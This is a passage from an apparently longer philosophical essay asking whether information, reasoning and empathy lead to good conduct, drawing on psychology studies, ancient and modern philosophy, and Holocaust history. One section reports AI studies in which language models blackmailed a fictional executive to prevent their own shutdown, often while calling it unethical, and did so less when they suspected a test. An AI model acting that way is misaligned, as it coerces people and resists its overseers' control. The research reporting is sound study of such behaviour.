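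This is compatible with the waiting-list experiment, because Law and colleagues measured how empathic people generally are, whereas Batson made people empathize with one child just before a decision that affected others. A person who feels for everyone she hears about may be fairer than most people and still be unfair when she has heard about only one of the people her decision affects. The empathy score is also an imperfect measure of feeling. It includes a reverse-scored psychopathy questionnaire, which gives less selfish and callous people higher scores whether or not they share anyone's feelings. And the study cannot show that empathy made anyone donate a kidney.

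Other research links compassion to a reluctance to decide by the number of lives saved. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports that 17 per cent of 508 participants said yes to a transplant that would sacrifice one person to save more. They scored lower on empathic concern than those who said no (19.9 against 24.5). But those who said no may have cared about all the patients equally and thought it wrong to kill any of them.

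Law and colleagues also found that among members of the public with high empathy, better reasoners attached more importance to making their help effective, while among those with low empathy, better reasoners attached less. Among the effective altruists, better reasoners gave away a smaller share of their income, perhaps because they thought more about what else they could do with the money.

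## Do knowledge and better reasoning improve conduct?

If accurate information and reliable reasoning make people good, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. They know the arguments for donating to charity and giving up meat, and their job is to work out which arguments are sound. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent several years checking whether ethicists behave better.

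### How ethics professors behave

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, list 18 comparisons, mostly between ethicists and philosophers in other fields. At conferences, they counted how often audience members talked during a paper, let the door slam or left cups behind. They looked up who had voted and who had paid the conference fee, and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. They also sent a survey to 980 professors in five American states, and 573 replied.

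Ethicists hardly ever behaved detectably better than other academics. In ethics sessions, 17 per cent of the audience left cups behind, compared with 18 per cent in other sessions. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of the emails, other philosophers 59 per cent and professors in other departments 58 per cent, but these differences could be due to chance. Ethicists did worse on library books. Among fairly obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf, 8.5 per cent of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of the others.

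Schwitzgebel and Rust then pooled 17 of the measures by counting how often people fell short of a norm, such as replying to students or voting at least once a year. Ethicists fell short 20.8 per cent of the time and other philosophers 21.1 per cent. With about 18,000 observations, a large overall difference between the groups is unlikely. But the total combines very different kinds of conduct, such as slamming doors and failing to donate, and it does not show whether ethicists are gentler with their children or quicker to resist a tyrant.

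The survey also asked professors what they thought was right. These are some of the results, in percentages:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals is bad | 60 | 45 | 19 |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37 | 33 | 45 |
| Think giving blood is good | 84 | 80 | 72 |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13 | 14 | 10 |
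| Think a typical professor should give to charity | 91 | 76 | 75 |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income | 66 | 42 | 63 |

Ethicists held stricter views but did not clearly act on them. More of them said they never ate mammals (27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers), but when asked about their last evening meal, a question that is harder to fudge, they were no less likely to report eating mammal meat. They also reported giving more to charity. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the professors that they would donate $10 to charity for a completed survey, the promise did not make ethicists more likely to reply, while it raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59 to 67 per cent.

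Professors' reports about themselves were sometimes far from accurate. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) identified 122 people who claimed to answer every student email and had received three fake student emails. Only 31 per cent had answered all three, though some professors later explained that they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they knew. Reports about voting were much more accurate. Of those eligible, 98 per cent said they had voted in the 2008 presidential election, and the figure in official records was 96 per cent. Ethicists were no more honest than other philosophers, since 56 per cent of each group gave at least one suspicious answer.

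Ethicists were also no more consistent in acting on their views. Their views about voting were a better predictor of how often they voted than other professors' views were, but their views about charity were a worse predictor of their giving. Across all the measures, the average correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

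*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) treats these results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power to change conduct. Other researchers have since surveyed professors in German-speaking countries and China, with broadly similar results, although the German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarians.

The comparison assumes that ethicists would behave like their colleagues if they had not studied ethics. If people take up ethics because their own behaviour troubles them, reflection might have raised their conduct from below average to average. Both groups also know a great deal. A chemist can know that she should answer her students without having read Kant, so a lifetime of reading Kant may add little to an ethicist's knowledge of such duties. The results are evidence about whether extra moral expertise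 makes educated people better, and a rationalist can add that no professor is perfectly rational. They are still some evidence against the view that each improvement in moral reasoning brings some improvement in conduct.

### What a class on eating meat changed

We can better test whether moral argument affects behaviour by giving the argument to some people and not to others. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Half of the discussion groups read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat and discussed it for fifty minutes. The other half did the same with an article about giving to charity. Students in both halves could also watch a short film on their topic.

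Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, known for his arguments against eating meat, expected students to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because he had seen so little change among the professors. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases over about $5 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the groups that had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity groups. The odds that such a purchase contained meat fell by about a fifth (an odds ratio of 0.78), or by nearly a third (0.69) in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual students. The effect did not fade over the several weeks the receipts covered.

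The researchers found only one student who had bought meat before the class and clearly stopped afterwards, so most of the change came from many students eating slightly less meat. When they gave students vouchers for another restaurant, only 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat.

All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in the earlier study were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The students may have copied them or reacted to the film, which showed factory farms. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues examined both possibilities in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). This time, most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and only half of the groups saw the film. In the other groups, the assistants tried to keep the discussion unemotional. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases, while it barely changed among students who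 had not taken the courses. The odds ratio was 0.73. The fall was about as large in groups led by meat-eaters as in groups led by vegetarians.

Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases among students who saw the film, and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who did not. The smaller fall only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students. But in an anonymous vote at the end of the class, 41 per cent of students who had not seen the film promised to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, compared with 36 per cent of those who had. Reading and calm discussion therefore seem able to change some people's behaviour without distressing pictures.

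Even so, the students' conclusions mostly did not carry over into what they ate. The proportion who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong rose from 37 to 54 per cent. After the class, 20 per cent of purchases by students who agreed included meat, compared with 26 per cent for those who did not agree. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports a wider gap between intention and behaviour in three trials. The documentary changed viewers' intentions a great deal, but it did not change what they ate.

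*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis from the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, concludes that no kind of message has been well validated as a way to reduce consumption of animal products in general. Red and processed meat seem to be easier targets, but people may replace them with chicken and fish. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan, 2025) reports that two reviewers were mostly critical of the meta-analysis and wanted a more systematic approach. The Riverside classes are not enough to show that every good argument has a similar effect. Singer's charity article seems not to have had one, since students who had just read his case against luxuries were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending large sums on them.

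### Are more intelligent people more generous?

The largest study of this question, *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025), covers 1.2 million people in Sweden and links cognitive ability scores to official records. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), people one standard deviation higher in intelligence were 40 per cent more likely to give to charity, 31 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. The association remained when Elinder and Erixson compared twins, who share a family background and many genes.

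This is good evidence of a tendency, but it doesn't show why intelligent people give more. A more intelligent twin may also earn more, which would make a donation a smaller sacrifice. Empathy may play a part too. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (2020) describes a survey in which taking other people's perspectives and feeling concern for them helped explain the link between intelligence and kind behaviour. People who scored higher on intelligence were also more likely to see being moral as part of who they are.

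Smaller experiments give more mixed results. In *Too smart to be selfish?* (Chen, Chiu and colleagues, 2013), students decided how to divide money. Those with higher mathematics scores in a university admissions test were more generous on both of the study's measures, but those with better grades were more selfish on one of them. *Intelligence and Prosocial Behavior* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2012) found that cleverer children behaved more generously than others in complicated games but not in simple ones. Han's team related this to costly signalling, the idea that people are generous partly to advertise their abilities.

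Cooperation can also serve self-interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In 2008, the economist Garett Jones combined experiments in which students at many American universities played this game repeatedly. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average admissions test score. But a player who betrays someone in a repeated game can expect retaliation, so a clever egoist would often cooperate too.

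Eugenio Proto and colleagues reported a similar result in 2019, after sorting players into groups with higher and lower intelligence scores. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally at the start, but over many rounds the high scorers came to cooperate nearly all the time, while cooperation among the low scorers declined. The high scorers seem to have been better at learning which choices earned them more. If intelligence had made them care more about each other, one would expect some difference from the start.

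### Does thinking longer make people more selfish?

In 2012, the psychologist David Rand and colleagues argued that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that deliberation makes them greedier. They used a game in which four strangers each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so a player who puts in a pound gets back only 50 pence, but the group gains. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait.

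Rand explained this by habit. In ordinary life, helping others usually benefits the helper, because they will meet again, and people carry the habit into the laboratory, where they won't meet the other players again. If they stop to think, they notice that this time they can keep the money without consequences. His 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies fitted the theory. Encouraging intuition over deliberation increased cooperation by about 17 per cent when cooperating could not benefit the player, and made no significant difference when it could.

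Later work counts against his claim. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published an attempt by 21 laboratories to repeat the experiment. Hurried and unhurried people contributed almost exactly the same amount. Among those who kept to the time limits, hurried people did contribute about 10 percentage points more, but two-thirds of the hurried players had missed their deadline, so this compares unusually quick people with nearly everyone in the other group. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments in a 2020 meta-analysis. They found a small effect of intuition, but it was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments in which the researchers had told people to rely on emotion.

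On the best reading, these experiments show that a little more thought makes people neither kinder nor more selfish on average. Even if Rand had been right, an egoist and a rationalist would have interpreted his result differently. The egoist would say people reasoned better once they saw they had nothing to gain by giving. A rationalist such as Nagel would say they noticed this but overlooked the reasons that other players' interests gave them.

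### Reasoning towards a conclusion already wanted

Benjamin Franklin recalled in his autobiography that he had given up eating fish because it seemed a kind of murder. Then, on a voyage, someone fried some cod, and it smelled delicious. He remembered seeing smaller fish in the stomachs of larger ones, and decided that if fish ate each other, he might as well eat them. "So convenient a thing it is to be a reasonable creature," he wrote, because one can find a reason for whatever one wants to do.

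Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. One form is myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and arguments more favourably when they support one's own side. In an experiment that Keith Stanovich and Richard West published in 2008, American students read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than an ordinary family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. When other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher admissions test scores were just as biased as the rest. Intelligence may help people find good arguments without making them look for arguments against their own side.

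The same thing can happen when someone wants to seem fair. In 1997, Daniel Batson and colleagues reported experiments in which people divided a pleasant task and a dull one between themselves and a stranger. The researchers provided a coin and said most people considered tossing it the fairest method. About half tossed it. Around nine in ten of those who did gave themselves the pleasant task, when a fair coin would have given it to about half of them. Perhaps some who lost told themselves that they had meant the other side to win, or that the toss had been for practice.

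Schwitzgebel and Rust consider whether ethicists use their training to rationalize what they want to do. An ethicist tempted to keep a library book might construct a justification for it, and then keep a book that a less reflective person would have returned. But if this happened often, ethicists should behave noticeably worse than others or hold views that fit their conduct unusually well, and the survey showed neither. Most of them condemned eating meat even though many had eaten it the evening before, which would be odd if they were choosing principles to excuse their conduct.

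People are often better at spotting bad reasoning in others than in themselves. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. If they are right, a lone thinker is likely to reason badly when her own interests are involved, while a group whose members have different interests may correct her. But a group has its own interests too, and will have no reason to correct a mistake that harms only outsiders.

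### The expanding circle

Singer offered a way out of this difficulty in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that people who live together have to justify their actions to each other. A man who takes the largest share of the meat cannot persuade anyone by saying "because I am me". He has to give a reason that others could accept, such as that he killed the animal, and then accept that reason when someone else has done the killing. Once people are used to this, they can see that their own group is only one among many, and that "because we are us" is no better a reason than "because I am me". The same reasoning eventually extends beyond humans to any creature that can suffer.

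Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that takes people further than they meant to go. They may have started to reason to win quarrels with neighbours, but once they accept a principle, its consequences do not depend on their wishes. He acknowledged that desires and social pressure can hold people back. He meant the argument to explain the direction of moral change over centuries, and it allows for many selfish individuals.

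In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the long run, and named the "escalator of reason" as one of five causes. He estimated that murder rates in Europe fell to between a tenth and a fiftieth of their medieval levels, and pointed to the end of legal slavery and judicial torture. In the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade, with some of the largest gains in abstract reasoning. Pinker suggested that people who practise abstraction find it easier to step outside their own point of view, and so to see what their violence is like for its victims.

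Other explanations fit much of this history just as well, and Pinker includes some of them among his five causes. When a king hangs murderers, people have less reason to kill, and less reason to strike first out of fear. Merchants who trade with a foreign city would lose business if they destroyed it. Murder rates in much of Europe had already fallen a long way before most people went to school. Courts and trade can reduce violence without anyone caring more about strangers, and violence could rise again if the courts collapsed or trade stopped being profitable.

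Concern for those who have nothing to offer is harder to explain by self-interest. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when the sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament abolished it in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain then spent nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years on suppressing the trade. Self-interest does not easily explain that spending, but Kaufmann and Pape traced it to religious reformers rather than to impartial reason. The reformers were mainly worried about corruption and sin in Britain, and governments needed their votes.

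Abolitionists also published the stories of people who had been enslaved, so compassion may have helped their cause as much as argument did. Their effects are hard to separate because campaigners appealed to both. The circle of moral concern has not always grown, either. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Far more animals now live on factory farms than when Singer wrote his book, although many more people have heard the arguments against factory farming. If reasoning does push a society towards wider concern, it does so slowly, and other forces can easily overcome it.

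### When a language model calls an act wrong and does it

Language models have been trained on more writing about ethics than any professor could read, so some researchers have asked whether the models' moral judgements predict what they do. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra had models state how far they agreed with various values and then choose between actions that expressed or went against those values. The choices often failed to match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied a good deal with the model and the situation. However, the models chose actions only in answer to questions, so the study did not directly test how they behave when they can act.

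In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. Many of the models tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical but sent the threat anyway because they judged it the most effective way to prevent the shutdown.

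More reasoning did not reliably help. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado took up Rand's question in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) by having models play games like the one with the common pot. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without working through a problem first, shared its points 96 per cent of the time. o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, shared 20 per cent of the time. The two models differ in other ways, but prompting a model to reason step by step also reduced its cooperation.

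All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Lynch's team designed the scenario to leave them few other options. The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation seemed to be an evaluation. It is also uncertain whether a model acts because of what it writes beforehand. It might write "this is unethical, but" because characters in novels often think this way before they do something wrong.

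The tests do show that a system can have wide knowledge of what people consider wrong, apply it correctly to an act it is considering, and still do the act. This is what one would expect if ability and goals can vary independently, as the orthogonality thesis holds. Internalists could again deny that the system's judgement was sincere.

The tests are much weaker evidence about a mind that also feels what others feel. Nobody knows whether these models feel anything, and many researchers doubt it. If they don't, they lack affective empathy, and Pearce would say they also lack information about the shame and fear they have read about. A model that blackmails a frightened man would then not be a counterexample to his view. If they do feel something, researchers would still have to find out whether the models felt the man's fear when they sent the threat.

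## Does anyone choose evil knowing it to be evil?

A language model that calls blackmail unethical and then sends the threat seems to do wrong knowingly. Socrates thought no human ever does this. If he was right and all evil comes from error, a mind with complete information and perfect reasoning would do no evil. But if some people do evil without making any mistake, such a mind might too.

### Socrates on measuring pleasure and pain

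In Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates rejects the common opinion that passion, pleasure or fear can overpower knowledge. Most people say they sometimes know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates tries to show that this explanation makes no sense.

Socrates starts by asking why people call heavy drinking bad. They object to the disease and poverty that come later, which are painful, and not to the pleasure of the moment. They call surgery and military training good, although these hurt, because they lead to health and safety. So people seem to judge everything by pleasure and pain, and "good" and "pleasant" are two words for one thing. Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "good", so that "he does evil knowingly because pleasure overcomes him" becomes "he does evil knowingly because good overcomes him", which sounds absurd.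 It can only mean that the man accepts a large evil in exchange for a small good, and Socrates thinks nobody would do that if he saw their sizes correctly.

People misjudge the sizes of pleasures and pains because near ones look larger than distant ones. Suppose a man would get 10 units of pleasure from drinking tonight and 15 units of pain from tomorrow's hangover, but tomorrow's pain looks a third of its real size. He compares 10 with 5 and drinks. If he measured correctly, he would compare 10 with 15 and stop. In Plato's account, Socrates concludes that giving in to pleasure is a kind of ignorance, which an art of measurement would cure. He adds that no one willingly pursues what he thinks evil, and that no one forced to choose between two evils takes the greater when he could take the lesser.

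The argument works only if all goods can be measured on one scale. Protagoras is reluctant to accept this at first, and says it is safer to hold that some pleasant things are not good. If loyalty is good for reasons unrelated to pleasure, a man who betrays a friend for pleasure has not merely miscalculated the amount of pleasure involved. Socrates also assumes that measuring correctly determines what a person wants. But tomorrow's hangover may still seem unimportant to a drinker who knows exactly how bad it will be, just as the sun still looks small to an astronomer who knows its size.

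Moreover, the drinker's mistake is about his own good. A tyrant who measured his own pleasures perfectly might give up wine and still tax peasants until they starved. In another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that doing wrong harms the wrongdoer more than suffering wrong would. If so, the tyrant has mismeasured too, but this gives him a reason to spare the peasants for his own sake, which is not benevolence. Sidgwick's axiom would require him to count everyone's pain equally, but that requirement doesn't follow from the art of measurement, which covers only how large each pain is.

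### Aristotle on weakness of will

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle replied that Socrates' view plainly contradicts the observed facts. Some people know that what they are doing is bad and do it anyway out of passion. The translation calls them "incontinent", and philosophers now usually say that they have weak wills. Aristotle found it hard to explain how people can act this way, and he conceded a good deal to Socrates in his explanation.

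Aristotle distinguished having knowledge from using it. A doctor who is asleep or drunk still has her medical knowledge, but she cannot use it. Aristotle thought that anger and sexual desire put people in a similar condition. A man in this state may say that he ought to stop, but he is like a drunk reciting poetry or an actor speaking lines. Suppose he has a rule against eating sweets, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant and sees that the cake in front of him is sweet. His appetite leads him to act on the thought of pleasure, and he eats without applying the rule to this cake. Aristotle admitted that Socrates seems to be right in a way, because passion overpowers the man's grasp of the particular case but not his general knowledge.

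Even so, more information would not help this man, who already has the rule and can see the cake. Aristotle quotes the proverb "When water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" Someone who acts against a conclusion he accepts gains little from hearing the argument again, and needs practice at resisting or a calmer temper instead.

Aristotle thought that wicked people, unlike weak-willed ones, believe they ought to do what they do, and so have no regrets. He compared the weak-willed man to a city that has good laws but ignores them, and the wicked man to a city that obeys its laws but has bad ones. He wrote that vice is "unconscious of itself", which sounds like Socrates because it makes the wicked ignorant of their own wickedness. But Aristotle considered them harder to cure than the weak-willed. He held that argument cannot teach people what to aim at in life, just as it cannot teach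 the starting points of mathematics, and that they learn this from a good nature or good habits.

If Aristotle is right, some evil rests on a mistake that no argument can correct. So even if all evil rested on mistakes, perfect information and reasoning would end it only if they could correct all of those mistakes.

### The guise of the good

The medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas held that people want whatever they want because it seems good to them, whether or not it is. This view, called the guise of the good, is weaker than Socrates' view that people always do what seems best to them. It requires only that they see *something* good in what they do. A thief can see that money is good and still believe that stealing it is wrong. Aquinas likewise said that a man who loves riches more than God's law may knowingly choose evil for the sake of riches.

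Elizabeth Anscombe defended a version of the thesis in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he says he wants it for no purpose, and that nothing about it appeals to him, we no longer understand what he means by "want". If he says he likes the smell, we can understand him, but he has then mentioned something he sees as good. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), compares desires to the way things look. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight, and revenge can likewise still seem good to a woman who has decided that it isn't.

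Augustine's theft of some pears looks like a counterexample to the view that people only choose what they see as good. In his *Confessions*, he recalls that when he was sixteen, he and some friends stripped a neighbour's tree one night and threw most of the fruit to pigs. He had better pears at home and says he loved the wrongdoing itself. But this explanation does not satisfy him. He thinks he would not have done it alone, and that he may have enjoyed the feeling of freedom from breaking a rule and getting away with it. People see both company and freedom as good.

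In John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil, be thou my good". Anscombe thought even this could make sense. If asked what is good about evil, Satan might say that by choosing it he keeps his will free and refuses to submit. David Velleman objected in "The Guise of the Good" (1992) that this makes Satan rather sappy, because he still loves the good and merely has odd opinions about what it is. A more convincing Satan would still think evil is evil, and want it for that reason. Velleman argued that belief aims at truth, but desire does not aim at the good in the same way. To want something is to treat it as a thing to bring about, and a person in despair may want to do something because it is bad.

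Michael Stocker had argued against the thesis in a different way in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). He pointed out that people who are tired, depressed or disillusioned may see clearly that something is good and feel no wish to pursue it. A politician who once cared about suffering people abroad may now want only a comfortable life for his family, although he still thinks helping those people would be better. Stocker added that people who hate someone can want to harm him because it is bad for him.

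Defenders of the thesis can nearly always find some good that the agent had in view, such as freedom, excitement or getting even. This makes the thesis hard to refute but less useful to anyone who hopes that knowledge will end evil. A man who expects to enjoy hurting his enemy may be right. Gibbard's Caligula could know all the facts and still see something good in every scream. Information would stop these men only if it showed them that their pleasure is not good at all, or that it matters less than their victims' pain, and also made them care about this.

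### Kant on evil for its own sake

Kant agreed that no human being does wrong just because it is wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that people always act either from respect for the moral law or from self-love, and that only a devil could do wrong for its own sake. In *Religion Within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), he based this on his theory of freedom. He argued that every cause works by some law, so a free will must have one too, and only the moral law suits a free being. Someone who rejected that law completely would be a free cause that worked by no law, which Kant considered a contradiction. He concluded that even the worst person still feels the claim of morality.

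But Kant thought that people do evil even though they know the moral law. He described three grades of evil. A frail person tries to do right for the right reason but is too weak to carry it through. Someone with an impure will does right, but partly for selfish reasons. A wicked person puts self-love above the moral law and obeys the law only when it suits him. Kant held the wicked person responsible because he chose this wrong order of motives. So one can deny that anybody loves evil for itself and still think that people regularly do what they know to be evil.

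Most philosophers now think Kant was wrong about which evil is worst. On his view, a merchant who tells the truth only to protect his reputation has the same kind of evil will as a man who tortures for pleasure. Self-love probably doesn't explain everything else, either. Suppose a man spends his last savings on a lawsuit to ruin a neighbour he hates, knowing that he will die poor. Kant could say that he does it for the satisfaction, and that satisfaction is a form of self-love. But then "self-love" has to be defined as broadly as defenders of the guise of the good have to define "good".

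### What perpetrators want

In *Evil* (1997), the social psychologist Roy Baumeister examined the motives of real perpetrators and found four main causes of cruelty. People may hurt others to get something they want, such as money or power, because someone has wounded their pride, because they believe a noble cause requires it, or because they enjoy it. Baumeister thought that enjoyment explained only a small part of the world's cruelty, although laboratory studies suggest that milder forms of sadism may be fairly common. He also thought that people usually learn to enjoy cruelty. Someone who feels sick after his first killing may feel less sick after his tenth, and come to like the relief or excitement that follows.

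Perpetrators seldom think of themselves as evil. Baumeister explained this partly by the "magnitude gap", his term for the victim usually losing much more than the perpetrator gains. A mugger may get a few pounds from a woman who is then afraid to go out for years. The mugging was a small matter to him, so he may honestly think she is exaggerating. This resembles the mistake about size that Socrates described, except that the distance is between two people instead of two times. Better information would correct the mugger's estimate of her loss, but whether it would stop him depends on whether he cares about that loss at all.

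Information might be more effective against wounded pride. Aristotle compared anger to a hasty servant who runs out before hearing the whole order. A man who hits a stranger for laughing at him might not have done it if he had waited and learned that the stranger was laughing at something else. But some insults are real, and someone who understands one correctly may still take revenge.

### Violence as a duty

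In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), Alan Fiske and Tage Rai gave idealists a much larger role than Baumeister did. They argued that most people who commit violence feel they ought to, because it seems to them the right way to protect, repair or end a relationship. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) gives the examples of gangs that defend their territory and brothers who kill their sisters to restore the family's honour. If Fiske and Rai are right, some cruelty comes from moral feeling rather than a lack of it.

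Rai and his colleagues used the idea to test the familiar theory that people become violent when they stop seeing others as human. They defined dehumanization narrowly, as failing to recognize that someone can think, feel pain and have emotions such as love and anger. They expected dehumanization to make people more willing to harm others for gain, but not more willing to punish those who seem to deserve it, because someone who wants to punish needs a victim who can suffer and understand why.

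In the first of five online experiments with Americans, 187 participants rated their approval of certain practices and then rated the minds of the victims. Those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more willing to accept sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39 between perceived humanity and approval). There was no such relationship for executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers (−0.01). The second experiment found the same pattern for drone strikes. Participants who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians were more likely to approve of strikes that killed them by accident (−0.34), but those who saw less humanity in ISIS terrorists were not clearly more likely to approve of strikes on them (0.11).

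The third experiment asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb. Some imagined doing it for $2 million, and others imagined doing it because the man recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read only that he was a man, and the rest read that he was John, 29, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. When money was the motive, the description made people less willing to hurt him (3.90 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.64). The description made no difference when the motive was punishment (4.13 and 4.04).

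Imagining violence also changed how people saw the victim. In the fourth experiment, participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated his capacity to think and feel lower than those who did not imagine harming him. Imagining doing it to punish an evil man did not lower the rating. In the last experiment, the stranger was asleep, so participants saw him as less able to think and feel to begin with. Imagining punishing him raised their rating from 2.98 to 3.60 out of 5, as if they needed him to be able to understand what was happening.

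Nobody hurt anyone in these experiments, and people may not know what they would do for $2 million. In the thumb experiment, the description was expected to have a larger effect for money than for punishment, but the effect was not reliably larger. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) retested one result from the paper with 855 people instead of the original 182. FORRT's page on the paper in an online atlas of replications lists the replication as successful.

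Other research seems to conflict with Rai's conclusion. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who felt more anger, disgust and contempt at a crime also dehumanized the offender more. Rai's team objected that such measures mix the denial of human qualities with insults, such as calling someone cold or unrefined. An angry person may call a murderer an animal while knowing that he is not one. When critics complained that the team's narrow definition of dehumanization left out too much, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018), in *Reply to Fincher et al.*, answered that its precision was an advantage.

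If the narrow claim holds, it is a problem for anyone who thinks that knowing a victim's mind must restrain us. A man who kills his sister for honour may know exactly how frightened she is, and may even love her. He may have some facts wrong. If he is acting on a false rumour about her, for instance, learning the truth might stop him. But if the rumour is true, it is hard to name an ordinary fact that he has missed. A moral realist will say that he is mistaken about what honour requires or how much it matters. To correct him, one would have to change his beliefs about right and wrong, and Aristotle thought that argument could not correct errors of that kind.

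### Was Eichmann thoughtless?

Arendt came to see Eichmann as thoughtless while reporting on his 1961 trial in Jerusalem for *The New Yorker*. He struck her as "terrifyingly normal". Ten years earlier, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she had described the evil of the camps as radical and impossible to explain by humanly understandable motives such as self-interest. Her account of Eichmann is more hopeful for someone who thinks evil is a failure of thought, since thinking might have stopped him.

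Historians have since disputed Arendt's picture of Eichmann. David Cesarani pointed out in his 2004 biography that she attended only part of the trial, and he described an official who came to embrace genocide. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Bettina Stangneth studied what Eichmann had said and written in Argentina, where he hid after the war. In long conversations in 1957, he told Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the Waffen-SS, that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews. Stangneth concluded that the dull bureaucrat in the courtroom was largely a role he played to save his life.

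Arendt's defenders answer that by "thoughtlessness" she meant an inability to think from anyone else's standpoint, which a fanatic can have too. That is a fair reading of her, but it means that Eichmann's failing was not ignorance. He had been to Auschwitz and had watched the killing at Chełmno, where the Nazis murdered people in gas vans, so he knew what happened to the people he deported.

The historian Christopher Browning suggested that Arendt had an important idea but chose the wrong example. His *Ordinary Men* (1992) is about a German police battalion sent to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gave the order with tears in his eyes and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at once. The battalion shot at least 1,500 people that day. Browning attributed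 much of this to conformity, since men who stepped out left the shooting to their comrades and risked looking like cowards. Trapp at least seems to have known that he was doing something terrible. He resembles Aristotle's weak-willed man, though he gave in to duty and obedience instead of pleasure.

### Does evil depend on muddled thinking?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that muddled thinking accompanies human cruelty wherever it occurs and has caused almost every great man-made disaster. He took the idea partly from George Orwell, who wrote in 1946 that governments call the bombing of defenceless villages "pacification" because most people could not bear a plain description. Yudkowsky asks whether the Inquisition would have tortured witches if everyone had been an ideal Bayesian, a reasoner who always adjusts beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Presumably it would not have,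 because there was no good evidence that witches existed.

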